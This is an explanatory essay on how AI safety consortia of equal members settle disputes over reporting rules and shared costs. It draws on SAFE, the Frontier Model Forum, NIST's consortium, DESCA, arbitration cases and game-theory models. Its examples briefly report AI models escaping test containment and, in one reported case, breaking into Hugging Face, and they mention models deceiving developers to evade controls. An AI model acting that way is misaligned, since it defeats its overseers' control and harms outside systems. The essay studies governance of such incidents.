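# How AI safety consortia of equal members settle disputes over rules and costs

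## Consortia of equals and the disputes they have

An AI safety consortium is a body that several independent organisations or states govern together for a shared task in AI safety. Its members may be competing companies, government institutes, universities or a mixture of these, and each keeps its own budget and lawyers. When two departments of one company interpret a rule differently, a manager can decide between them. A consortium of equals has no such manager, so its members have to reach agreement themselves or agree on who will decide.

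### What the members share

Some consortia share reports of things that went wrong. In August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology firms, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, and cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would have to warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. It would also have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, tool calls and credentials involved. Leading AI companies already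 have a narrower exchange, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

Governments share evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Nine countries and the European Union form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first guidance document on good testing practice appeared this year, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network's third joint test, on AI agents (models that plan and use software tools by themselves), is one example of how members divide the work. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the half on fraud and leaked information, France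 and Kenya supplied extra tasks and tools, and six members translated the material and checked the results in their own languages. Britain led the half on cyberattacks and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, while other institutes reviewed the transcripts. Members made all of these contributions in kind, as staff time, language skills and computing.

Test facilities also need money. The EU has four large ones for AI products, in fields such as health and farming, and the European Commission puts the budget of each at 40 to 60 million euros. The health facility has 51 partners, according to EBRAINS, a research infrastructure that takes part in it. These sites help companies test products under realistic conditions, a wider purpose than safety research, but they indicate how much money and how many parties a shared test facility can involve. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety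 Institute International Network* (2024), the American government's AI safety consortium had more than 200 member organisations in 2024, and its tasks also included testing environments.

### Equal votes and equal power

Members have equal power when none of them can impose a decision on the rest. This requires their votes, vetoes and outside options to be roughly balanced. An outside option is what a member gets if it leaves or the talks fail.

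Suppose a consortium consists of three rival AI laboratories, A, B and C, with one vote each, and two votes carry a motion. C's vote decides the outcome whenever A and B split, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote, and the same is true for the other two members. But if A and B share an interest and always vote alike, C's vote never decides anything, even though the members are formally equal. Members with unequal votes can also have equal power. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision requires 51, any two of them make a majority, so the member with 2 votes is as useful an ally as either of the others.

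Requiring all three members to agree gives each a veto, so two cannot join together to outvote the third. But a veto also favors whatever arrangement applies when the members reach no decision. If last year's cost shares carry over until everyone accepts new ones, the member with the lowest share can keep it by withholding agreement.

A member's outside option, meaning what it could get alone, affects its share of the gains even when members have equal votes and vetoes. Suppose two members together gain 10 from cooperating and would get nothing alone. An even split gives them 5 each. If one of them could earn 4 alone, it would not accept less than 4, so only the remaining 6 would be open to bargaining. Splitting that 6 evenly would give it 7 in total and the other member 3.

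The proposed AI bodies show the same gap between formal and real power. The SAFE draft provides for neutral operation, so that no single vendor controls the findings. But SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance behind SAFE, which had more than 120 members. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed cases in which their models attacked real systems during tests, the kind of event SAFE would study. Equal votes in SAFE give its members no power over a company that has the information but stays outside.

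Founders can also gain an advantage before anyone votes, by writing the definitions under which newcomers, even those with a full vote, will be voting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). A Chinese summary of that reporting by 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would write rules for reporting incidents and decide which models need evaluation, and that its membership terms were still undecided. Some in the industry fear that the body will make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open-source models, to help set standards.

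### Rule disputes and cost disputes

A, B and C have two disputes. The first is over a rule in their agreement, "report serious incidents promptly". During a test, one of C's models tried to break out of its closed environment, but the barriers stopped it. A thinks C must report the attempt, C thinks nothing reportable happened, and B is undecided. This is a rule dispute, a disagreement about what an agreed but unclear rule requires in a given case. No member wants to repeal the rule or claims to be exempt from it.

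Both A and C could find support in the literature. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents, which favours A. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also favours A, since it recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. C could cite the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which reserves formal reports for events above a defined threshold and leaves most near misses to voluntary exchange. The policy brief's warning about vague definitions applies to all three members, because each organisation interprets such definitions for itself and the resulting reports are hard to compare. Governments and companies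 still agree to loose wording, such as "serious cyber and AI control incidents" in a recent non-binding declaration described in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

A dispute much like the one between A and C has already arisen under public law. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against each part of that definition. They ruled out three of its four categories, which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls,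 outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the first two conditions arguable and the last the hardest to meet, and judged the overall answer "far from clear". A California official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026), but OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to GovAI. C has a stronger case for silence than OpenAI had, because C's model never left its environment, whereas OpenAI's agents got out and did damage.

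Shared evaluations also produce disputes over rules. In the cyberattack half of the joint test, UK AISI found that the two models had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Whether those failures should count is debatable, because the tasks could still be solved by other routes. The institutes were studying method and had anonymised the models, so they had less reason to fight over this than rival laboratories comparing their own products would.

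The second quarrel between A, B and C is a cost dispute, a disagreement about who bears the money, staff, computing or liability costs of the shared work. The three run a test facility that costs $15 million a year. C offers to pay $7.5 million, but A and B say it owes $9 million, leaving $1.5 million a year in dispute. Nobody proposes an equal split of $5 million each, so the members already accept that C should pay the largest share. Each side can derive its figure from a recognised method of dividing shared costs.

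In practice, a dispute over rules is often also a dispute over costs. Under A's reading, C has to write up the failed escape within days, preserve the logs, pay lawyers to check the text and give two competitors an account of its weak spots. The SAFE draft would put its members in a similar position because, as Axios pointed out, it has no formal safe harbour, meaning no legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. The burden also falls more heavily on laboratories that test thoroughly, because they will see more contained failures than those that hardly test, and a broad reading of "incident" would require them to report those failures. Arnold and Llerena see a related danger in laws that attach reporting duties to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, which gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously.

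It is worth asking who would pay under each reading of a rule. The narrower approach to near misses comes from the Frontier Model Forum, and the companies whose fees fund the Forum are among those that would have to file the reports. There is still a respectable argument for the approach, since a flood of minor reports can bury the serious ones. To find out which kind of dispute they have, A and B could offer to pay for C's report and shield C from any resulting liability. If C then drops its objection, the dispute was about cost and the members could have settled it with money. If C still objects, they disagree about what the rule means.

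### Ways to settle, by how much control the parties give up

Negotiation leaves the parties in full control, because they deal with each other directly and each can refuse any offer. A, B and C might meet at 8.25, halfway between the two figures, or C might pay 9 in exchange for more hours at the facility. They can also trade across disputes. For example, C might report the failed escape in a short note in return for A and B accepting a lower payment.

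Mediation brings in a third party who can propose a settlement but cannot impose one. The mediator can ask each side privately what it would accept, and can suggest a figure that neither side wants to name first. The members give up some privacy and some control over how the talks are run, but they can still reject the proposed settlement.

Consensus is a decision by the whole membership that no member opposes strongly enough to block. Standards organisations usually require only the absence of sustained objection, not unanimous support. Silence counts as acceptance, so a member that dislikes a proposal has to speak up and keep objecting. Someone, normally the chair, must also judge whether an objection still stands, and a chair who may declare consensus over one member's continuing protest has considerable power. Despite the chair's power, consensus belongs with negotiation and mediation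 under cooperative resolution, in which the parties themselves accept the settlement.

In a peer vote, the members decide and the outcome binds the losing side. B would settle the rule dispute by siding with A or C. On the facility, A and B would presumably outvote C, saving themselves a combined 1.5 a year. Peers know the subject and can decide quickly, but they may be voting on how much they themselves pay. A peer vote lies between cooperative and arbitrated resolution because the decision comes from inside the consortium but does not need the losing side's agreement.

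The members can instead put a narrow question to a technical expert and agree in advance to be bound by the finding, which lawyers call expert determination. C helps to frame the question but has no vote on the answer, and the members still decide everything outside that question. An expert could establish whether C's model ever reached an outside network, or how many hours each laboratory used the facility. Knowledge of computer security does not settle whether a failed escape is "serious", however, because that depends on what the members meant by the word.

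Members give up the most control in arbitration. One or more arbitrators hear both sides, interpret the agreement and rule on the whole dispute, and the parties agree beforehand to accept the ruling. Courts in most countries enforce arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958 and will not normally reconsider the merits, so a member that thinks the arbitrator was wrong has little recourse. The parties still help choose the arbitrator and set the terms. For example, they could let the arbitrator pick any figure between 7.5 and 9, or require a choice between the two. Arbitration and the expert's binding finding are both forms of arbitrated resolution, in which a third party decides.

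A member can also leave, which ends a dispute without settling it. If C leaves, A and B must cover the whole 15 themselves or accept a smaller facility, and C must test its models elsewhere. A and B will probably never see a report on the failed escape. The rule also remains unclear, and A or B may have the next contained failure.

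## What the documents of AI safety bodies say about disputes

The options A, B and C have in their two disputes depend on what they signed. A member with a grievance would want the documents to state who decides, who pays, how a member can leave and where a dispute goes if talks fail. For many AI safety bodies, these questions have no public answer. If an agreement is public but has no article on disputes, a dissatisfied member has to negotiate, sue or leave. If the agreement is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories have agreed on an arbitrator or have never discussed the matter.

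### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the existing body that most resembles the consortium of A, B and C. Its six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board representative from each firm, and an executive director leads the organisation. The report does not give the voting rule, so it does not show whether the firms have equal power.

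With six seats on the board, the voting rule could make a large difference. If every member votes yes or no, 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes are three-three ties, which a simple majority rule would leave undecided unless somebody had a casting vote. A unanimity rule would let any one firm block a decision. The Forum's bylaws presumably specify the rule. Some of its governance papers may be obtainable, because the Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers trade associations, and such bodies must show their application for tax exemption and their recent annual returns to anyone who asks.

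Member fees pay for the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Membership* criteria require firms to commit to at least three years of financial support, but do not state what a firm would owe if it left early. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If fees supplied all of the 2025 revenue, each firm would have paid $500,000 on average, which is unlikely to cause a serious dispute among companies this rich.

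Not all the firms paid for a larger expense, the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. Its money came from the four founding firms (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropists. Amazon and Meta are not listed as supporters. When only willing members pay, the members avoid disputes over how much the others should contribute. Costs can still shift to firms that did not contribute, however. The Meridian Institute, which had managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum, which all six firms support, took over the management. There is no public sign that any of them objected.

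The Forum's main legal text is the information-sharing agreement that all its member firms signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum worked for a year with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what the firms would share and to set up legal protections. It has published a description of the agreement but not the agreement itself. The description shows where a dispute over rules could begin. One of its three categories, "capabilities of concern", covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as model autonomy. If A, B and C had signed this agreement, A could argue that a model that tries to break out of its test environment has shown model autonomy.

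C would not need to answer the argument, because sharing under the agreement is voluntary. A firm that keeps a failed escape to itself breaks no promise, whatever "capabilities of concern" means. Voluntary sharing avoids most disputes over what a member must report, but it leaves A and B without the report. Disputes are more likely over what a firm does with information it has received, for example if it used confidential information about a rival's weakness in a sales pitch. The agreement's private text may well cover that case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, dated February 2026, reports that the organisation's legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange confidential.

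By then the firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models. Unless those companies become members, they will have no seat on the board that oversees the sharing protocols. At a workshop in May 2026, the Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so neither they nor A could ask it to rule on whether an incident is reportable by law. It also advised against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident.

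The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have more authority. The Information reported that the three companies want to launch it, as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, it would set out how laboratories must carry out their existing safety promises and would accredit independent auditors. The planners had not agreed whether it should test models itself.

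Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA's hearing panels decide whether a firm has broken a rule, and the firm can appeal, first within FINRA and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Member firms must also take most business disputes with one another to arbitrators in FINRA's own forum. If the laboratories copied this system, they would have arbitration for both of the disputes between A, B and C.

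The reason brokers comply with FINRA's rulings would be harder to copy in the planned authority. American law bars most firms from trading securities for the public unless they belong to FINRA, so a broker that dislikes a ruling usually cannot resign without giving up that business. No law requires an AI laboratory to join the authority. Unless customers, insurers or governments came to insist on membership, a laboratory that lost a ruling could leave and go on selling its models, which would make the authority's rulings weaker than FINRA's.

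### NIST's consortium, where one party decides

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought together more than 280 organisations. Each signed an agreement that gives NIST's consortium manager "final authority in all decisions" and has no article on disputes. Members pay 1,000 dollars a year and can leave on 30 days' notice.

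This public text has no clause on disputes. NIST could do without one because the manager decides when members disagree about what a rule requires. The fee is also small and the same for everyone, so members have little reason to argue about it, although staff time may cost a member far more. A member that cannot accept a decision can leave within a month. The arrangement is efficient, but it works because the members are not equals. A, B and C could copy the wording only if they agreed on a manager whom all three would obey.

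The dominant party can change the consortium's purpose, as NIST did in 2026. On 29 May NIST renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and redirected it towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. By October NIST's invitation to new members described the goal as a measurement science for "super intelligence" and made the consortium's activities subject to change with the priorities of NIST and the government. A group of equals would have had to negotiate a change on this scale, or at least vote on it.

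NIST's announcement said that existing members "must sign an amendment", but the official notice of the same day said only that members "may be asked to sign amendments" (NIST, 2026). The difference would matter to an organisation that wanted to stay under the old terms. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, explain how a member could have a misspelt name or a wrong contact person corrected in its draft, but they include no route for a member that objects to the terms themselves.

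One of the new terms limits what members may say in public about the consortium to a short statement written by NIST. The agency promises "appropriate action" against members who go further, and wants to see opinion articles before they are published. This term could easily lead to disputes, for example over whether a remark at a conference counts as a public statement. NIST interprets the agreement and is also a party to it.

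The public can't check whether the amendment also changed the fee, the manager's authority or the notice period, because NIST gives the new agreement template only to applicants that qualify. A 2026 sample agreement for a NIST consortium on food measurement suggests that the agency's standard terms have changed little. It again gives NIST's manager "final authority in all decisions" after consultation with a steering committee on which every member has a representative, and again lets either party end the agreement on 30 days' notice. To change the terms under the sample, NIST proposes identical changes to all members and can immediately expel any member that does not sign in time. If the AI agreement has a similar clause, members in 2026 had to accept the new purpose or leave.

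### The international network and the declarations

Nobody has final authority in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that ran the joint tests of AI agents. The network seems to have published neither a voting rule nor a procedure for disputes. Its founding text of November 2024 is a mission statement, in which the members declared common aims without taking on legal duties. The way they divided the joint tests is consistent with working by agreement. An institute that dislikes a project can decline to work on it. That protects each member from being outvoted, but it does not settle a disagreement between two institutes over how to score a test they have already finished.

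Political declarations leave even less to adjudicate. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its reported measures are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which concern how each company governs itself, not how signatories settle disagreements with one another. An auditor might find that a company had broken its promise, but the other five could do nothing with that finding except complain.

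The Paris call for AI safety and security goes somewhat further toward joint action. Canada, France and four other countries signed it with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut systems down when things go wrong, and follow common technical standards. Each of these promises could lead to a dispute over rules, since signatories may disagree about, for example, how early a warning must come or how serious a failure must be to require a shutdown. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

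There appears to be no public record of an arbitrated dispute within an AI safety body. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because arbitration is usually private and the parties often promise to keep even its existence secret. A simpler explanation, though, is that the bodies are young and most of what they ask of members is voluntary, which leaves few duties for an arbitrator to rule on.

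### Two texts with a procedure

European research consortia have a more developed model for settling disputes. DESCA is a template agreement that universities, institutes and companies adapt for joint EU-funded projects. Each partner has one vote in a general assembly, and decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. A partner can veto a decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its work, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or other legitimate interests. The partners must then make every effort to find a solution that satisfies all of them.

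These rules would put C in a strong position in the test facility dispute. A and B have exactly two-thirds of the votes, so they could resolve that C pays $9 million. C could then try to veto the resolution by arguing that an extra $1.5 million a year severely affects its costs. A and B might reply that this sum is trivial for a company of C's size. The rules set no figure for "severely", so the partners could end up in a second dispute, over whether the rules allow C's veto.

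C would be in a weaker position in the dispute over the failed escape, because DESCA does not let a partner veto a finding that it has broken its own obligations. A and B could vote that C had breached the reporting rule and give it formal notice, which under the template allows 30 days to fix the breach. If C still refused and the breach was substantial, the assembly could declare C in default and end its participation. The restriction is sensible, because otherwise a partner could block any finding against itself. But it also gives A and B a reason to present an honest disagreement about what the rule means as a breach.

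C would then rely on the article on disputes for protection. DESCA requires the partners to try to settle amicably first. If that fails, the template's options include mediation under the rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), arbitration, and the courts. The partners choose among these when they draft their agreement. After the assembly has voted on what the agreement means, a mediator can therefore reopen the question, and an arbitrator or judge can overrule the majority.

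Leaving costs more under DESCA than under NIST's terms. A departing partner must pay back the money it has received, except what the funder has accepted as properly spent. A partner in default must also cover, up to a limit, the reasonable extra costs the others incur in finishing the work. Terms like these make a threat to leave less effective in bargaining. But the EU funds these projects, so a partner that leaves also loses its grant. Three laboratories spending their own money would have no grant to lose, so they would have to write the whole penalty for leaving into their contract.

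DESCA is also limited as a guide for AI safety because it is built for research partners who typically quarrel over late work, money and inventions, and who can wait some months for an answer. A dispute about whether a model is dangerous may need a faster one. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty on superintelligence written for this second kind of dispute. Under Article XI, a state that doubts another's compliance first asks that state for clarification and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, can bring in the head of the agency that would administer the treaty. A separate article covers protective action against a state that appears to be building what the treaty forbids.

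The draft is a proposal by one research group, and no state has signed it. It is still a useful comparison because the group had to consider what happens when a procedure is too slow. A state that believed a rival was months from superintelligence would hardly wait for a panel to finish its hearings. Older bodies also have written procedures, such as those in the ITER Agreement for an international fusion reactor and the rules of MLPerf, a benchmark in which rival chip makers compete.

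### Who appoints the arbitrators when there are three sides

An arbitration clause written for two parties can fail when a consortium uses it. The usual clause provides for three arbitrators: each side names one, and those two, or an institution, choose the chair. This gives both sides equal influence over the panel, which makes the result easier for the loser to accept. In a dispute among three parties, a three-member panel has too few seats for each party to name an arbitrator and still have a neutral chair.

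The leading case arose from a consortium of three companies, BKMI, Siemens and Dutco, that had agreed to build a cement plant in Oman. Their agreement provided for three arbitrators under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris. Dutco later brought claims against both partners in a single arbitration. It named its own arbitrator, and the ICC required BKMI and Siemens to name one jointly. They did so under protest, arguing that the claims against them were different and that each was entitled to choose its own arbitrator. The arbitrators decided that the panel was properly formed, and the Paris court of appeal agreed.

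In January 1992 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that result. It held that the parties' equality in appointing arbitrators is a matter of public policy, and that a party can give it up only after the dispute has arisen. Dutco had chosen one of the three arbitrators by itself, while its opponents had to share the choice of another. Accepting the clause when they signed the consortium agreement did not waive the companies' right to equality, because they could not yet know who would be on which side.

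A, B and C would face the same uncertainty. In the cost dispute, A and B want the same thing from C, but they may disagree about which arbitrator to name together. If C wins and pays only $7.5 million, A and B have to divide the remaining $7.5 million between them, and each may prefer an arbitrator who would make the other pay the larger share. In the dispute over the failed escape, A and C are opponents and B is undecided. Putting B on either side would give it a position it has not taken, but if B is left out, the ruling would not bind it, and B could keep interpreting the rule its own way when its own model tries to escape.

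Arbitration institutions responded by allowing themselves to appoint every arbitrator if necessary. Since 1998 the ICC's rules have let its court, which supervises its arbitrations, appoint all three arbitrators when parties on the same side cannot agree on a name. This keeps the parties equal because none of them chooses an arbitrator. A consortium can also agree from the start to have an institution appoint a single arbitrator. WIPO's expedited arbitration, one of the routes in DESCA, uses one arbitrator and so avoids most of the difficulty.

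Both solutions take away a member's power to choose an arbitrator, which members of a consortium may value. Few people understand both contracts and the containment of AI models, and a laboratory may trust a ruling more if it has picked one of the people who make it. As a compromise, all members could agree on a list of acceptable arbitrators while they are still on good terms, and an institution could draw from the list when a dispute arises. Each member would then have the same influence on the choice, however the members divide in the dispute.

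### What competition law allows rivals to agree

A settlement that satisfies A, B and C may still be illegal. American and European competition law forbids agreements between rivals that restrain competition, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Good intentions are not a general defence. The legal risk for a safety consortium depends on what its members agree to do. Members that tell each other about a jailbreak can each repair their own models and go on competing. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers get less than competition would have given them, and the agreement looks like a limit on output even when the motive is safety.

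Lawyers have given this warning about the cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down together, proposed that the American government consider an exemption for work on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought the companies did not need one. The two may disagree less than it seems, because common test methods probably need no exemption, while a joint slowdown might. But Lehane gave no details of the companies' discussions, so it is hard to say which he meant.

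Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, shares the fear that the leading laboratories could use safety standards to keep their lead. An American case shows how companies can do this by influencing how an unclear rule is interpreted. In the 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. An executive of a competing manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft an inquiry to the committee, and its chairman's reply made devices like Hydrolevel's look unsafe. The competitor's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

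Peer votes on rules carry a legal risk that an outside ruling largely avoids. If laboratories A and B vote that C broke the reporting rule, and C's customers hear of it, C can claim that two competitors used a safety rule to damage its business. Even if the claim is unfounded, A and B would have to defend themselves in court. An arbitrator who sells no models has no competitive motive to rule against C. Because the members compete, an independent accountant is also better suited to the cost dispute. Whoever calculates fair shares has to know how many hours each laboratory used the facility and for what, and that information could reveal when a new model is due.

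None of this makes a joint facility or an incident exchange unlawful. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Joint research ventures that register with them also face lower damages if sued. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement fits that guidance because it is limited to technical risks and lawyers check compliance with competition law.

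The law limits what members can offer each other in a settlement. C may pay more for extra hours at the facility, but it cannot safely pay more for A's promise to stay out of one of C's markets. An arbitrator's approval does not make such a bargain safe. In *Eco Swiss* (1999), the European Court of Justice decided that a national court must set aside an award that conflicts with EU competition law if it would set one aside for breaching national rules of public policy. Courts usually refuse to reconsider an arbitrator's decision, but this is an exception.

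## Theory of unclear rules and third-party rulings

A, B and C could have avoided their quarrel over the failed escape if their agreement had listed every event that a member must report, but the list would have been long. Suppose that whether an incident is serious depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the model left its closed environment, whether it deceived its operators and whether the testers meant to provoke it. Ten facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and the lawyers would have had to decide each combination before anybody had seen a case. They would also have missed any behavior of the next generation of models that nobody had foreseen.

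### Why rules stay incomplete

Economists call an agreement with gaps of this kind an incomplete contract. Moore and Hart (1988) observe in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that parties often can't specify everything that might happen. In particular, they may be unable to describe events in enough detail for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later which one occurred, even when the parties themselves know. Engineers at A and B might recognise from C's logs that the model was looking for a way out, while a judge would see only a series of failed network requests. The parties can partly make up for the gaps by agreeing in advance on how to revise the terms.

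The theory drew criticism almost from the start. If all the members know what happened and only the court does not, they could sign a contract that asks each of them to report the event and fines them all if the reports differ. The court would then not need to understand the event itself. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, Hart and Moore (1999) considered objections to the theory, especially from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, and built a model to give it a firmer basis. A contract with these fines would be weak in practice for A, B and C because all three might prefer to cancel the fines once they fell due, and a member that expected this would have little reason to report honestly.

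A and C agree on what the model did but disagree on what "serious" means, so better evidence would not end their dispute. They need someone to interpret the rule and a reason to comply with that interpretation.

### How repeated dealing enforces a rule

Members that expect to keep working together have a reason to comply even if no court would enforce the rule. Suppose cooperation is worth $3 million a year to each member. A member that breaks the rule once, for example by hiding an incident before a product launch, gains an extra $2 million that year. The others then end the consortium, and nobody gets anything from it again.

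Whether the breach pays depends on how much the member cares about the future. The discount factor, d, measures this: if d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. An honest member receives 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A member that cheats receives 5 now and nothing later. Honesty is at least as good if 3/(1 − d) is 5 or more, which requires d to be at least 0.4. In general, if cooperation is worth v a year and a breach gains g, the condition is

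d ≥ g/(g + v).

Most companies would easily meet a threshold of 0.4 if d reflected only their impatience for money. But d also falls when a member doubts that the consortium will matter next year. If a laboratory thought it had a 65 per cent chance of getting so far ahead within a year that it no longer needed its rivals, its d would be at most 0.35. A larger temptation raises the threshold, so if hiding the incident would save a launch worth 15, d would have to be at least 0.83.

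### What an interpreter is worth

In this calculation, the members always recognise a breach when they see one. Now suppose that each year there is a probability p that the others take an honest act for a breach and end the consortium. C's silence about the failed escape could lead to this, since C believes it complied and A believes it is hiding something. The relationship survives each year with probability 1 − p, so its value to a member, V, is this year's benefit plus the discounted chance of having the same relationship next year:

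V = v + d(1 − p)V, which gives V = v/(1 − d(1 − p)).

With d at 0.9 and no misreadings, V is 30. If p is 0.1, the consortium lasts ten years on average and V drops to 15.8, so a fairly small risk of misunderstanding cuts V almost in half. If p is 0.05, V is 20.7. An interpreter who lowers p from 0.1 to 0.05 is therefore worth 4.9 to each member, even without the power to enforce an interpretation. Each member could pay the interpreter up to 0.7 a year and be no worse off than without one.

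The interpreter also makes honesty more attractive, because members have more to lose when the relationship is likely to last. With misreadings, the condition for honesty becomes d(1 − p) ≥ g/(g + v). For the launch worth 15, the right-hand side is 0.83. At p = 0.1 the left-hand side is 0.81, so the laboratory hides the incident. At p = 0.05 it is about 0.86, so the laboratory reports it.

More members mean more chances for a misreading. If the yearly risk of 0.1 comes from three members, each equally likely to be misread, ten such members would face a risk of about 0.3, and V would be only 8.2. But an interpreter is worth little to members with short horizons. At d = 0.5, cutting the yearly risk of a misreading from 0.1 to 0.05 adds less than 0.3 to V. Laboratories that expect the whole field to look different in two years may therefore be unwilling to pay for an interpreter, however unclear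 their rules are.

Members can also reduce the damage from misreadings by punishing less. If a breach gains a member only 2, suspending cooperation for a year is enough to deter it, because the member loses 2.7 in today's money. With p = 0.1, V is then 27.5, compared with 20.7 when members use an interpreter but end the consortium over a breach. Adding an interpreter who halves the misreadings to the one-year suspension would raise V by only 1.2. For small matters such as late reports, mild penalties therefore help more than an elaborate procedure. Interpretation helps most where the temptation is large and only a heavy penalty deters.

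Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, explain how somebody without power can affect powerful companies. Their model has one seller, two buyers and no police or courts that can punish. The buyers can punish a bad delivery only by refusing to buy for a while, and one buyer's refusal is not enough to deter the seller. For example, if the price is 10, an honest delivery costs the seller 5.5 and the discount factor d is 0.9, an honest seller earns 17.1 over two periods. If it cheats one buyer and loses only that buyer's next order, it earns 18.6, so it cheats. If cheating one buyer loses it both buyers' next orders, it earns only 14.5, so it does better to be honest.

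The buyers therefore have to act together, but each has its own view of what the seller owed, and neither can predict the other's. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution, such as a merchants' guild or village elders, that publicly classifies each delivery as wrongful or not. When it rules a delivery wrongful, both buyers boycott the seller, even if only one was harmed. The unharmed buyer gives up a period's trade because continuing to buy would show everyone that it no longer supports the classification. The seller would then stop fearing boycotts, and that buyer would lose its protection. It joins the boycott only if the institution's rulings match its own judgement often enough to make the protection worth having.

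In the dispute over the failed escape, B is like the unharmed buyer. A alone may not be able to make C report, and B will not risk its relations with C over A's reading of the rule, but it might over the reading of an interpreter it trusts. The interpreter must therefore satisfy every member whose help is needed to punish a violation, which favours general and stable rules that are open to each member's arguments. It need not satisfy members whose help is not needed. In an example from Hadfield and Weingast, two buyers belong to an elite and a third is a peasant. If the two elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the classification may ignore wrongs against the peasant. The same could happen to a small laboratory in a consortium with two very large ones.

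The model proves that such an order can sustain itself once it exists, but does not cover how the parties would come to choose the institution. It also leaves out buyers who threaten a boycott over a delivery they know was fine. A could similarly accuse C over the escape to get a better deal on the facility.

*Scaffolding* (Hadfield and Bozovic, 2016) provides some evidence that companies use contracts in this way. It draws on interviews with 30 Californian businesses about how each managed an important relationship with another organisation. Two-fifths, all small firms, described ordinary relationships in which they hardly used written contracts. The rest described relationships that mattered for innovation. These firms wrote detailed contracts with their lawyers and consulted them often, yet they too had little use for the courts. If a partner broke the contract, they would stop working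 with that partner, and others in their small industries would hear why.

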